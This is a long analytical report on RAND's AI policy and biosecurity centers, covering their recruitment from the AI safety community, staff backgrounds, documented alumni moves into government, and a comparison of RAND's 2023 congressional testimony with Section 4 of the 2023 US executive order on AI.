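Peter Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* (2025) is better evidence of personal ties. Wildeford works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies US federal AI policy. In summer 2025 he wrote in his newsletter that TASP was "rapidly expanding" in its work on computing power, US policy, Europe and talent. He named three of the researchers leading the teams and invited anyone with questions to message Michael Aird, a RAND manager who had previously helped run IAPS. The post was public, but readers who already knew Aird or Wildeford could probably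 learn more about the jobs than strangers.

In promoting the jobs, Wildeford promised "unparalleled access to classified government work" and "direct policy influence." Both claims go beyond what RAND wrote in its advertisements. He also said the jobs were open to non-Americans, who generally could not get the US clearance required for the classified access he promised.

The same post advertised jobs inside the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, as well as at other think tanks. Readers who wanted to work in government did not need to go through RAND first. They might still have preferred RAND for its pay, since the British institute offered a policy analyst £44,195 to £48,620, well below what RAND paid residents. Wildeford said he had not applied an "ideological filter" to the jobs and often disagreed with the organizations on the list.

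Outlets with little connection to effective altruism also publicized RAND's openings. RAND used ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with security clearances, to advertise the 2025 resident post, the research lead post, the *Technical AI Policy Associate* post and an AI security resident post paying $118,500 to $261,400. That Black Chemist, a newsletter for scientists, presented the TASP fellowship as a way into technology policy.

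RAND's selection rules may have helped the AI safety community more than its choice of websites for advertising the positions did. The advertisements for resident and associate positions both required a strong interest in the center's subjects and accepted personal blog posts as evidence of it. Many people in the community had written about severe AI risks online for years, often without holding an academic post. Someone with a conventional career in defense policy might have had better credentials but no evidence of an interest in AI.

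A critic could see recruiting from the AI safety community as a way to hire people who already agreed with the funders. RAND could answer that few people outside it had studied the subject in 2023, so any employer looking for such knowledge would have recruited from the same small group. The advertisements fit both explanations. Records of whom RAND turned down, and of how the people it hired first heard of the job, would help decide between them.

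### Michael Aird and the size of the center

Aird's career links the AI safety community, the RAND center and one of RAND's donors. IAPS's *Michael Aird* lists earlier positions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. He co-directed IAPS until November 2023 and became a fellow at RAND. According to Longview's *Michael Aird*, he joined TASP in its early months and rose to associate director of RAND CAST.

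Aird now leads AI grantmaking at Longview, which also advises donors. He is also an adviser to IAPS, an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a board member of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The fellowship led to a management job at RAND and then to his job at Longview. Neither biography lists a government post.

RAND listed Longview among its unrestricted donors for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Aird's last title at RAND uses a name that the center adopted only in October 2025, so he probably moved to Longview after it made that gift. Nothing in the two biographies connects him with the gift. A future funding request from RAND would raise a more serious question, because he could be judging a center he helped build. His Longview biography does not mention whether he would stay out of such a decision.

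Longview says that Aird "helped the center grow to 100+ people." RAND called CAST "a 75+ person center" in an advertisement online in June 2026. Both could be right, since Longview's figure may include fellows, part-time staff and adjuncts whom RAND left out, or may describe an earlier peak. The team working on the geopolitics of AGI could also explain part of the gap, because it belonged to TASP in July 2025, but RAND listed a separate center for that subject by March 2026.

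By either figure, the center is large for a program that began in 2023. If the full cost of each person were $150,000 a year, 75 to 100 people would cost roughly $11 million to $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy's AI-program gifts, at about $15 million a year, could have covered most or all of that, although RAND also had other donors and spent part of the gifts elsewhere.

### Where staff and fellows had worked before

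A small sample of careers gives a more balanced picture than Aird's alone. It covers 13 people whose public biographies or staff entries place them at TASP, the Meselson Center or RAND CAST as employees or fellows. It leaves out five of the eight leaders RAND lists for the center, because the list gives only their job titles. For this count, an AI safety organization is one that works mainly on severe risks from AI or on global catastrophes. Internships and advisory board seats do not count as earlier jobs.

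| Main earlier work | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 2 | Michael Aird, McKenna Fitzgerald |
| US government | 3 | Jeff Alstott, Matt Chessen, Steph Guerra |
| Older part of RAND | 1 | Henry Willis |
| Other work or internships | 5 | Allison Berke, Ashley Lin, Sella Nevo, Gaurav Sett, Kevin Wei |
| None given | 2 | Gabriel Kulp, Marianne Lu |

Fitzgerald handles external engagement on AI as a resident at the center. RAND says she was previously a research manager at MATS and deputy director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. She then worked on federal AI policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. She also worked for the Israeli consulate, which the table leaves out because it counts only US government posts.

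Guerra, who heads the center's work on AI and biology, came to RAND from government. She led strategic partnerships at CAISI under both the Biden and Trump administrations and worked on biodefense policy in the White House, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra* also lists the Department of Veterans Affairs, where her work included opioid safety. Chessen had been a career diplomat and deputy science and technology adviser to the secretary of state before he became a TASP fellow, according to Lawfare's *Matt Chessen*. He had already led the State Department's AI strategy. Alstott, TASP's founding director, had worked in the White House and the intelligence community.

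Willis heads the center's work on biological risk and resilience. He is also a senior policy researcher at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, which suggests that he came from the wider organization, but RAND's staff list gives no dates. The fellowship could not recruit people like him because RAND barred its own staff from applying. A low count of existing RAND employees among the fellows therefore results from this rule and is weak evidence about the center's ties with the rest of RAND.

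The five people in the "other" row had varied backgrounds:

- Nevo, the center's director, came to RAND from Google, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026).
- Berke, a bioengineer, directs a program on chemical and biological weapons at the Middlebury Institute and teaches at Stanford alongside her RAND job, according to her biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.
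- Wei had worked in the technology industry and studied in Beijing.
- Lin had done research at Georgetown's CSET, at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technology and national security, and at US Southern Command.
- Sett had interned at the Federal Reserve Board, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Washington Post.

Some of these classifications are debatable. According to edX, Nevo co-founded a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact and sits on the advisory board of ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster. The Org, an online staff directory and a weak source for such details, also lists him as the founder of Effective Altruism Israel. A broader definition would put him with Aird and Fitzgerald. Lin would belong in the government group if her time at Southern Command was a job rather than an internship.

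MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes his work at RAND on protecting AI data centers and his computer science degrees but no previous employer. Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* gives only her fellowship and a Stanford degree. Either of them could have a background in AI safety or in government that these short biographies leave out.

Seven of the 13 people had been fellows. Of those seven, only Aird had clearly worked for an AI safety organization, and only Chessen had clearly had a government career. The fellows in this sample look mostly like young researchers and technologists. However, three of the 13 people have a connection to MATS. Aird is on its board, Fitzgerald worked there, and Kulp has a profile on its website.

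A sample of 13 is too small to estimate shares for the whole center. Even if it were random, the two people from AI safety organizations would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 45% (a 95% confidence interval), and the three former officials with a share of about 5% to 54%. The sample is also not random, because people who publish, speak at conferences or hold senior posts are more likely to have public biographies. People also choose what to put in their biographies, and involvement in effective altruism is often unpaid and may not appear.

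Three other RAND researchers fall outside the sample because their biographies do not place them at the center. RAND says Kyle Kilian spent 15 years in the Defense Department and the intelligence community. He then worked at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment and at the Transformative Futures Institute, so he would count as both a former official and someone from AI safety. Beba Cibralic, who studies AI governance, had been a responsible AI lead at JPMorgan Chase and a visiting scholar at Cambridge, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Beba Cibralic*. Emma Borden is associate director of RAND's separate center on the geopolitics of AGI. The Center for a New American Security's *Emma Borden* lists several posts in the Pentagon's policy office between 2021 and 2025.

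Chessen, Guerra and Borden were former officials who already had government contacts and experience when they arrived at RAND, which preferred to hire such people as residents. If one of them later took another federal post, they would be returning to an earlier career, and RAND might have had little to do with it. Evidence of the fellowship's influence would be stronger if someone like Lin or Wei, who had little or no earlier government work, took a federal job soon after leaving RAND.

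## Career records: moves from RAND into agencies, Congress and AI evaluation bodies

By December 2025, Lin had moved from the RAND fellowship to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Hers is the only move out of RAND's AI and biosecurity centers that public biographies have clearly established so far, though a fuller search of staff lists at BIS, the Pentagon and Congress could well find others. RAND claims many more destinations but gives no names or numbers.

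### RAND's claim about its alumni

In July 2025 RAND advertised for AI policy residents at TASP and told applicants that alumni had taken important jobs at seven public bodies, three AI companies and other think tanks, and that some had founded technology initiatives. RAND gave applicants for more technical jobs at the same center a slightly different list.

| Type of employer | List used by the policy and AGI teams | List used by the technical team |
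|---|---|---|
| White House | NSC | NSC |
| Defense Department | Included | Included |
| Commerce Department | BIS and US AISI | "Commerce" |
| Congress | Included | Included |
| Foreign and EU bodies | UK AISI and EU AI Office | UK AISI and EU AI Office |
| AI companies | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Known dates | July 2025 | June to November 2025 |

The two lists are consistent about government. BIS and US AISI both belonged to the Commerce Department, so "Commerce" could refer to the same people, although it could also cover someone in another bureau. Only the policy teams mentioned Anthropic. RAND's August advertisement for a technical associate left it out, but its list ended with "among others", so the omission doesn't mean that nobody went to Anthropic.

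The technical team was using its list in June, before the policy teams' July advertisement, and RAND still used it in November, so neither list replaced the other. The lists differ because different teams were hiring, and the difference is poor evidence of any change in where alumni worked.

RAND used the name "US AISI" in July, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the change to CAISI in June, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. RAND may have meant people who joined under the old name or reused old text.

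The lists contain very little information about how many people held these posts. "Alumni" means at least two people. Seven people could account for all seven public bodies, or fewer if some held more than one post. RAND gave no upper limit.

It is also unclear whether RAND meant alumni of TASP or of the whole organization. The advertisements seem to mean TASP's alumni, in which case everyone on the list had left within about two years of the center's start. If RAND meant the whole organization, the mention of the Defense Department would be unremarkable, because people have moved between RAND and the Pentagon for decades. The mentions of US AISI and the EU AI Office are more informative for applicants, since neither body existed when TASP began.

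RAND was probably thinking of real people at every institution it named, because it knew where former colleagues had gone and applicants could ask about them at interview. But it was also recruiting, and "important roles" could describe a senior adviser or someone in a first job.

By April 2026 the claim was missing from at least one of the center's advertisements. RAND advertised for an AI policy resident at the merged center without mentioning alumni or the officials who used its research. It may have rewritten its standard text after the merger, or it may have become wary of drawing attention to the subject. The advertisement also offered a three-year term, whereas earlier residents had started with one year. The longer term gives residents less reason to look for a government job right away.

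### The people whose careers can be checked

A person counts here as having moved from RAND into government if an official biography, an employer's page or the person's own page shows a paid post at TASP, the Meselson Center or RAND CAST, followed by a government post. Only Lin qualifies. The table also includes two people who worked for RAND and a government body at the same time, and three who went from government to RAND.

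| Person | RAND role | Public post | Order and dates | Entry route to the public post | Public portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Lin | TASP fellow | Strategic coordinator, OSTP | RAND first; at OSTP by December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bill Anderson-Samways | Contract AI policy researcher, center not stated | UK AISI | Both at once, in or after February 2025 | Part-time secondment | Not stated |
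| Jeff Alstott | Founding director, TASP | Expert, National Science Foundation | Both at once in April 2025 | Expert; hiring authority not stated | Technology forecasting and returns on research spending |
| Steph Guerra | Head of AI and biology, RAND CAST | CAISI | Government first | Not stated | Strategic partnerships |
| Emma Borden | Associate director, AGI geopolitics center | Defense Department | Government from 2021 to 2025, then RAND | Not stated | Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia; the Middle East |
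| James Gimbi | Visiting technical expert, RAND CAST | US Senate | Government first | Congressional Innovation Fellowship | Emerging technology and homeland security |

Borden works at RAND's separate center on AGI, so she would not count even if she had moved in the other direction. Her case is still useful because that center grew out of TASP.

### Ashley Lin and export controls

Lin probably moved from RAND to OSTP in the second half of 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation still described her as being at RAND in August 2025, though she may have moved slightly earlier if that profile was out of date. The foundation and The Wire China, a news magazine, both identify her as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow. Georgetown's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy, where she holds a student fellowship, listed the OSTP job by December 2025 and mentioned earlier research at RAND without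 naming a center.

Georgetown gives her title as strategic coordinator but not her duties, her employer of record or how OSTP hired her. It describes her time at RAND as past, so RAND probably did not lend her to the White House. She could have a temporary federal appointment or a political one, or an outside organization could be paying her while she finishes her master's degree.

At RAND, Lin studied how well US export controls work and how a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would affect supplies of computing power. *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls*, a RAND newsletter item from February 2025 by Lin and her colleague Lennart Heim, was a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reportedly built new AI models for a fraction of what similar American ones cost. Lin and Heim argued for more targeted controls that responded faster to new developments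 in AI, while some commentators concluded that limits on chip exports had backfired and that the government should lift them. Lin and Heim also suggested giving BIS more capacity to detect and prevent violations.

That last suggestion is specific enough to look for in official texts, most obviously the AI Action Plan of July 2025. OSTP drafted the plan under its director, Michael Kratsios, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks. The plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and enforcing existing rules more strictly. Stricter enforcement is close to what Lin and Heim had wanted.

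But Lin appears to have joined OSTP after it published the plan, so she could hardly have brought the idea in as an employee. The drafters could have got it from RAND's response to the White House's public request for comments, or from anyone else who wanted stricter enforcement, a common position in Washington at the time. A similar recommendation in two documents is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other.

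After Lin joined OSTP, the government loosened one of the main controls. On January 13, 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, and began judging applications case by case. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters must make several certifications, including one that identifies any remote users their customers have in certain countries of concern.

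Someone who wanted tighter limits on Chinese computing power would probably see the new rule as a step backward, but case-by-case review with checks on remote users could also be seen as a more targeted control. A goal consistent with both tightening and loosening controls is too general for its influence to be traced in a legal text. BIS wrote the rule, and nothing in Lin's biographies connects her with it.

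The subject of her research overlapped with OSTP's work. Kratsios said publicly that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls and that the administration was looking beyond chips to other American-made components. It is not known whether her research overlapped with her own duties, since a strategic coordinator might work on export policy or might arrange meetings between the people who do.

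The fellowship probably helped Lin get the OSTP job, because it gave her publications on a subject that interested the White House. But her earlier research or her studies at Georgetown, which sends many graduates into government, could also have led to the job. No public record shows who told her about it or recommended her.

### Congress, the Defense Department, BIS and the NSC

Public biographies do not yet include an example that supports RAND's claim about Congress. The congressional work they list came before RAND. Gimbi led teams that responded to cyberattacks, then advised a Senate office through a sponsored fellowship, according to RAND's *James Gimbi*. He now works on secure AI at RAND CAST and teaches at RAND's graduate school. Borden worked for Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, before she joined the Pentagon.

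Outsiders could check moves into Congress more easily than moves to most of the other destinations. The House and Senate both publish the names and pay of their employees, so anyone with a list of former RAND fellows could check it against those records, though compiling the list would be harder. The payrolls would not include fellows whose stipends came from an outside sponsor.

Borden's career also shows that someone can move between the Pentagon and an AI center without working on AI policy in government. CNAS lists her as principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, an adviser to the under secretary on several other regions, and a country director for part of the Middle East. RAND hired someone who knew how the Defense Department makes policy. If a RAND alumnus went to the Pentagon to do similar regional work, RAND could truthfully list the department among its alumni's destinations,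 even if the alumnus brought no AI proposals there.

A record of a named person moving from RAND to BIS would be more useful than one for almost any other agency, because RAND's technical team published detailed work on the rules that BIS writes. That work included analysis of the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 BIS regulation that limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. If a researcher had proposed one of the framework's provisions at RAND and then joined BIS while the agency was drafting the text, outsiders could compare the wording and the dates. RAND said it had alumni at BIS but did not say when they arrived or what they worked on.

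Moves to the NSC are also hard to trace, because most of its staff are on loan from other agencies. A former RAND researcher there might be publicly listed only as an employee of, for example, the State Department. Junior staff rarely get official biographies.

Personnel records would answer many of these questions. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) relied on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act about Benjamin Buchanan, who went to the White House from Georgetown, not RAND. According to the records, Matheny had hired him on an IPA assignment, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

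OSTP has to answer Freedom of Information Act requests, so someone could ask for Lin's appointment papers. Congress and the NSC are exempt. Even at covered agencies, a requester usually has to identify a person or an office, and RAND's list doesn't name the people.

### The American and British evaluation bodies

The best-known of US AISI's publicly announced early leaders did not come directly from RAND. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, ran an AI division at the University of Southern California.

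Two other senior people had worked in the White House. Mark Latonero had been deputy director of OSTP's AI office and helped lead its international policy work, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Conrad Stosz, the head of policy, had directed AI work at the Office of Management and Budget. MeriTalk reported that he arrived on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and announced in August that the job had become permanent. The record of his entry is unusually clear because he described the change on LinkedIn.

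Christiano's appointment shows that people from the AI safety community could join the institute's leadership without going through RAND. RAND's unnamed alumni there may have held less senior jobs, which the department had no reason to announce. Guerra is the only named person with ties to both the institute and RAND CAST, and she moved from CAISI to RAND.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes more about its staff as a whole than about individuals. It says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. More than 100 technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". A former RAND fellow could easily be among them, and because the description is so broad, its omission of RAND is only weak evidence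 that none is.

Anderson-Samways is the clearest named link between RAND and UK AISI, but he was still at RAND when his biography was written. According to IAPS's *Bill Anderson-Samways*, he spends most of his time as a contract researcher at RAND and also works part-time at UK AISI on secondment (on loan from an employer). He was also a senior researcher at IAPS, so it is unclear whether RAND or IAPS lent him to the institute, and which paid for his time there.

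At IAPS he worked on partnerships between governments and companies on the security of advanced AI. This subject fits UK AISI well, because the institute depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. IAPS doesn't list his duties at the institute, so it isn't possible to tell whether the institute used any proposal from his research. IAPS also places the institute in the Cabinet Office, although it belongs to the science and technology department. That could be a mistake, or he may have worked with officials in both places.

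Secondments like this can give a think tank influence and information sooner than a resignation can. The researcher learns what officials need and can still publish about it elsewhere, while the institute gets specialist help without creating a permanent job. A count of only the people who left RAND would miss these secondments.

### Jeff Alstott's overlapping jobs

Alstott has the best documented career in both government and RAND's AI work, but it was not a move from the center into government. He worked in the White House before becoming TASP's founding director, and he later held a role at the National Science Foundation (NSF) alongside his RAND job.

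He began in the intelligence community as a program manager at IARPA, the research agency that Matheny once directed. His projects there covered AI, biosecurity, methods of analysis, and forecasts of science and technology. According to SCAI, he also helped lead working groups on how intelligence agencies collect and analyze information about AI. He was director for technology and national security at the NSC and assistant director for technology competition and risks at OSTP. TASP's research on technology competition and risks closely matched the portfolio he had held at the White House before moving to RAND.

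As of April 2025, Alstott was running an NSF program on technology forecasting and on getting better returns from research spending. The program was closer to his earlier intelligence work than to the AI safety community's agenda, since better forecasts would be useful for almost any technology. NSF funds research and does not regulate AI companies, so his post there is an unlikely route for a proposal such as mandatory reporting of large training runs.

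The overlap still meant the head of a donor-funded center helped run a federal program. How much that matters depends on facts his biography leaves out, such as how many days he worked for NSF, whether he influenced which researchers received money, and which RAND matters he had to avoid. His part in drafting the 2023 executive order is a separate question.

Alstott is not on the list of the merged center's leaders that RAND published in 2026. The list does not show whether he left RAND or took another job there, so concluding from it that he moved into government would be a guess.

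### After the change of administration

Most of President Biden's political appointees lost their jobs when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, while career civil servants could generally stay. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's approach, looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and ten people from a Defense Department office. Most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some had joined AI companies.

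The known moves into RAND fit that pattern. Borden left the Pentagon in 2025, and Guerra came from CAISI. RAND was recruiting when many experienced officials needed new jobs, so some of the movement toward it resulted from the election, and any growing think tank would have attracted officials in the same way.

RAND's 2025 lists may also include jobs that had already ended. A former fellow who joined Biden's NSC in 2024 and left in January 2025 would still count as having "gone on to" the NSC. Without names, outsiders can't tell which people still worked in government that summer and which had left after a few months.

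Lin's case is different because she entered the Trump White House, after the president had revoked the 2023 executive order. Georgetown's page still lists the OSTP post as her current job. Her move is evidence that experience at RAND did not rule someone out under a Republican administration and that the fellowship could place people in one, although one case can't show how common such moves were.

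Any RAND alumni still at CAISI would have seen its leadership and name change again. CyberScoop reported that its director, Chris Fall, was stepping down in July 2026 and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead it in the meantime. The government has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST.

The center still tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which RAND CAST also studies, so a biosecurity researcher from RAND could do familiar work there. Its other tasks include looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The overlap with RAND's research does not by itself show that RAND shaped the center's tasks, because the companies and several federal agencies had been studying the same risks.

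### Why nobody can calculate a placement rate

A placement rate is the share of departing staff and fellows who entered government. The public record includes neither the number who left the center nor the number who then entered government. The center's current headcount can't be used instead, because it excludes people who have left and includes many who may never leave for government.

Even a rough estimate has to allow for moves that nobody publicizes:

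$$\text{documented moves} = \text{leavers} \times \text{share entering government} \times \text{share whose moves are documented}$$

Lin's case alone can't confirm or refute RAND's claim, because one documented move is consistent with very different rates of movement into government. In a hypothetical case where 60 people had left, 20% of them had entered government and public biographies recorded one in 12 of those moves, there would be 12 moves and one would be documented. If instead 100 people had left, 2% had entered government and public biographies recorded half of those moves, there would be two moves and one would still be documented.

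Her case suggests that public biographies miss a good deal. OSTP is not on either of RAND's lists, and no named person at the seven public bodies RAND did list clearly meets the test. If RAND's claim is accurate, all the moves behind it are missing from this record. A longer search would probably find some of them, but others may never have been publicly recorded.

Of the seven fellows identified in public biographies, only Lin is known to have taken a government post afterward. That is 14%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 58%. Some of the seven may still have been at RAND when their biographies appeared.

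A junior analyst at BIS may have no public profile, and someone working for an administration hostile to AI regulation might leave out a fellowship that critics associate with effective altruism. Other profiles list only "RAND", as Georgetown's did for Lin, so a reader can't tell whether the person worked at the AI center or elsewhere in an organization of about 2,000 people.

Security rules widen the gap at national security agencies. RAND preferred to hire researchers who could get a clearance, and those who later got one may work in offices that do not publish staff names. Some intelligence employees can't disclose their employer. A researcher who joined the Commerce Department to write public technical standards is much easier to find than one who joined the Pentagon to assess Chinese AI.

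Other errors would make the count too high. Former officials who returned to their old departments would be counted as having moved, and someone who worked at the NSC and then at BIS could be counted as two successes in a list of institutions.

The record is also incomplete because the program is young. A fellow who started in late 2023 and stayed the full three years would not leave until late 2026, so some of the first fellows may not yet have taken their next job.

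## Drafting records: RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND helped the White House with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. A RAND spokesperson confirmed this, but RAND and the press described the help differently. Although RAND's drafts are not public, outsiders can compare the order with what two RAND leaders proposed in public testimony to Congress that year.

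### The reports of RAND's role

Politico first reported RAND's role in the order in December 2023, in Brendan Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Bordelon relied partly on an unnamed AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. A Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the committee's top Republican, summarized Politico's report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4, which covers safety and security.

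Cruz also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help days before the signing. If that remark came from the recording, Matheny made it to colleagues, not in public.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, gave a more modest account, saying that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI quotes him as saying that RAND does research and then shares its "analysis and expertise with policymakers." Both accounts could be true, because the same people could have suggested an idea first and written language for it later. Matheny had a reason to play up RAND's influence when speaking to his staff, while Hiday was answering a critical reporter and had a reason to play it down.

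The unnamed researcher thought that making the first recommendation mattered more than writing the text. In comments to Politico, repeated by the partisan news site Liberty Nation, the researcher described a think tank that helps officials write up their own priorities as a "technical assistance operation", but said RAND had become an "influence operation" because it had been the "initial recommender for key provisions."

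Cruz, DailyAI and Liberty Nation all took their accounts of the drafting from Politico, so they do not corroborate it. DailyAI made the strongest claim, that RAND helped draft "the final documents", but cited no other source for it. The independent evidence is RAND's confirmation that it helped, which does not establish how much of its wording survived. *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), the Benton Institute's summary of Cruz's letter, begins its list of questions with a request that RAND explain its role in detail.

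### What Section 4 required

The order, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on November 1, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and gather information from it, for national defense. The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, for example by helping people build biological weapons or by evading human control. Companies that were developing such a model, or showed that they intended to, had to report:

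- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

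Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duty covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the general threshold in about 12 days:

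$$\text{training time} = \frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

Real training runs are less efficient, so a month would be more realistic. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. A developer could therefore train a reportable biological model on a cluster far below the reporting threshold for clusters.

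The order's general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Alstott had told the Senate in September 2023 that this was several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system, so the threshold was aimed at future models. Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model," but its thresholds were much narrower than that.

Section 4 was less strict about synthetic DNA. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The order directed OSTP to write a framework within 180 days that would "encourage" these companies to check the sequences and the customers. It did not directly require the companies to do so, but agencies that fund life-sciences research were to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

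### How RAND's proposals developed during 2023

RAND's public proposals became much more specific in the months before the order. In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested that officials consider a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track high-performance computing hardware, but gave no thresholds. Six weeks later, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) advised the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models.

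Matheny took the reporting proposal to the House in June in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this time with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) built on Matheny's testimony and added rules for DNA synthesis.

| Subject | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
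| Legal basis for reporting | Defense Production Act | Not specified | Not specified | Defense Production Act |
| Training runs | 10²⁷ "bit operations" | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, for security rules | 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological models | None | None | None | 10²³ operations |
| Clusters | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Length of synthetic DNA | None | None | 50 base pairs | None |

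The April testimony is closest to the order's mechanism, because Matheny named both the legal authority and what companies should report. His training threshold may have changed less between April and June than it seems. US chip export rules at the time multiplied each operation by the number of bits in it. If Matheny counted the same way, 10²⁷ bit operations would equal roughly 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ ordinary operations, depending on whether the chips used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

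The shared figure of 10²⁶ is much weaker evidence than a less round number would be. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the training compute of the largest existing models would probably have chosen it.

The order's cluster threshold was much higher than those Alstott and Matheny proposed, so whoever set it either rejected RAND's public figures or never used them. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A cluster would therefore have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s to reach the order's threshold, at least five times the number Alstott proposed and 50 times the number Matheny proposed.

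None of the four testimonies contains a counterpart to the biological threshold. It could have come from RAND's unpublished drafts, since RAND had people working on AI and biology, but it could also have come from officials or another outside adviser.

### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. In a footnote, he tells readers to compare the whole testimony with the whole order, but he does not go through the recommendations one by one. The table below does so for Section 4. In a full match, the order would impose the same duty as the recommendation on roughly the same people. In a partial match, it covers the same activity but imposes a weaker duty or applies to a narrower group. In a weak match, the two share little more than the subject.

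| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provisions in Section 4 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Owners report large clusters; Commerce proposes rules on identifying foreign cloud customers; no security duty for clusters | Partial |
| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them secure against theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what security measures they take | Partial |
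| 3. Independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests; no independent assessor and no power to hold a model back | Weak |
| 4. A legal safe harbor lets companies and government share safety problems | No safe harbor; an advisory board gives advice on AI security and incident response | None |
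| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices verify their customers | OSTP encourages customer screening; agencies require it of their grantees' suppliers | Partial |
| 6. Sellers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length for danger | OSTP encourages sequence screening, with the same funding condition; no set length | Partial |

Cruz's claim is wrong if "captures" means that the order adopted the recommendations, because Section 4 partly matches five of the six and fully matches none. His claim would be fair if he meant only that the order and the testimony addressed many of the same topics.

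Alstott's second recommendation would have required a company with poor protection for its model weights to improve it, whereas the order allowed the company to comply by truthfully describing that protection. Officials might then have put pressure on the company, but the reporting duty alone did not require any change.

The third recommendation was the most ambitious, and the order fell far short of it. Alstott compared the review he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He said at the hearing that no part of government had clear authority to deal with an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). He expected Congress to decide which agency should get that authority, so by his own account the main part of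 this proposal needed a new law.

The order required the Department of Homeland Security to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" the training and release of models. Those recommendations could have led to something like Alstott's proposal, but the order did not commit anyone to it.

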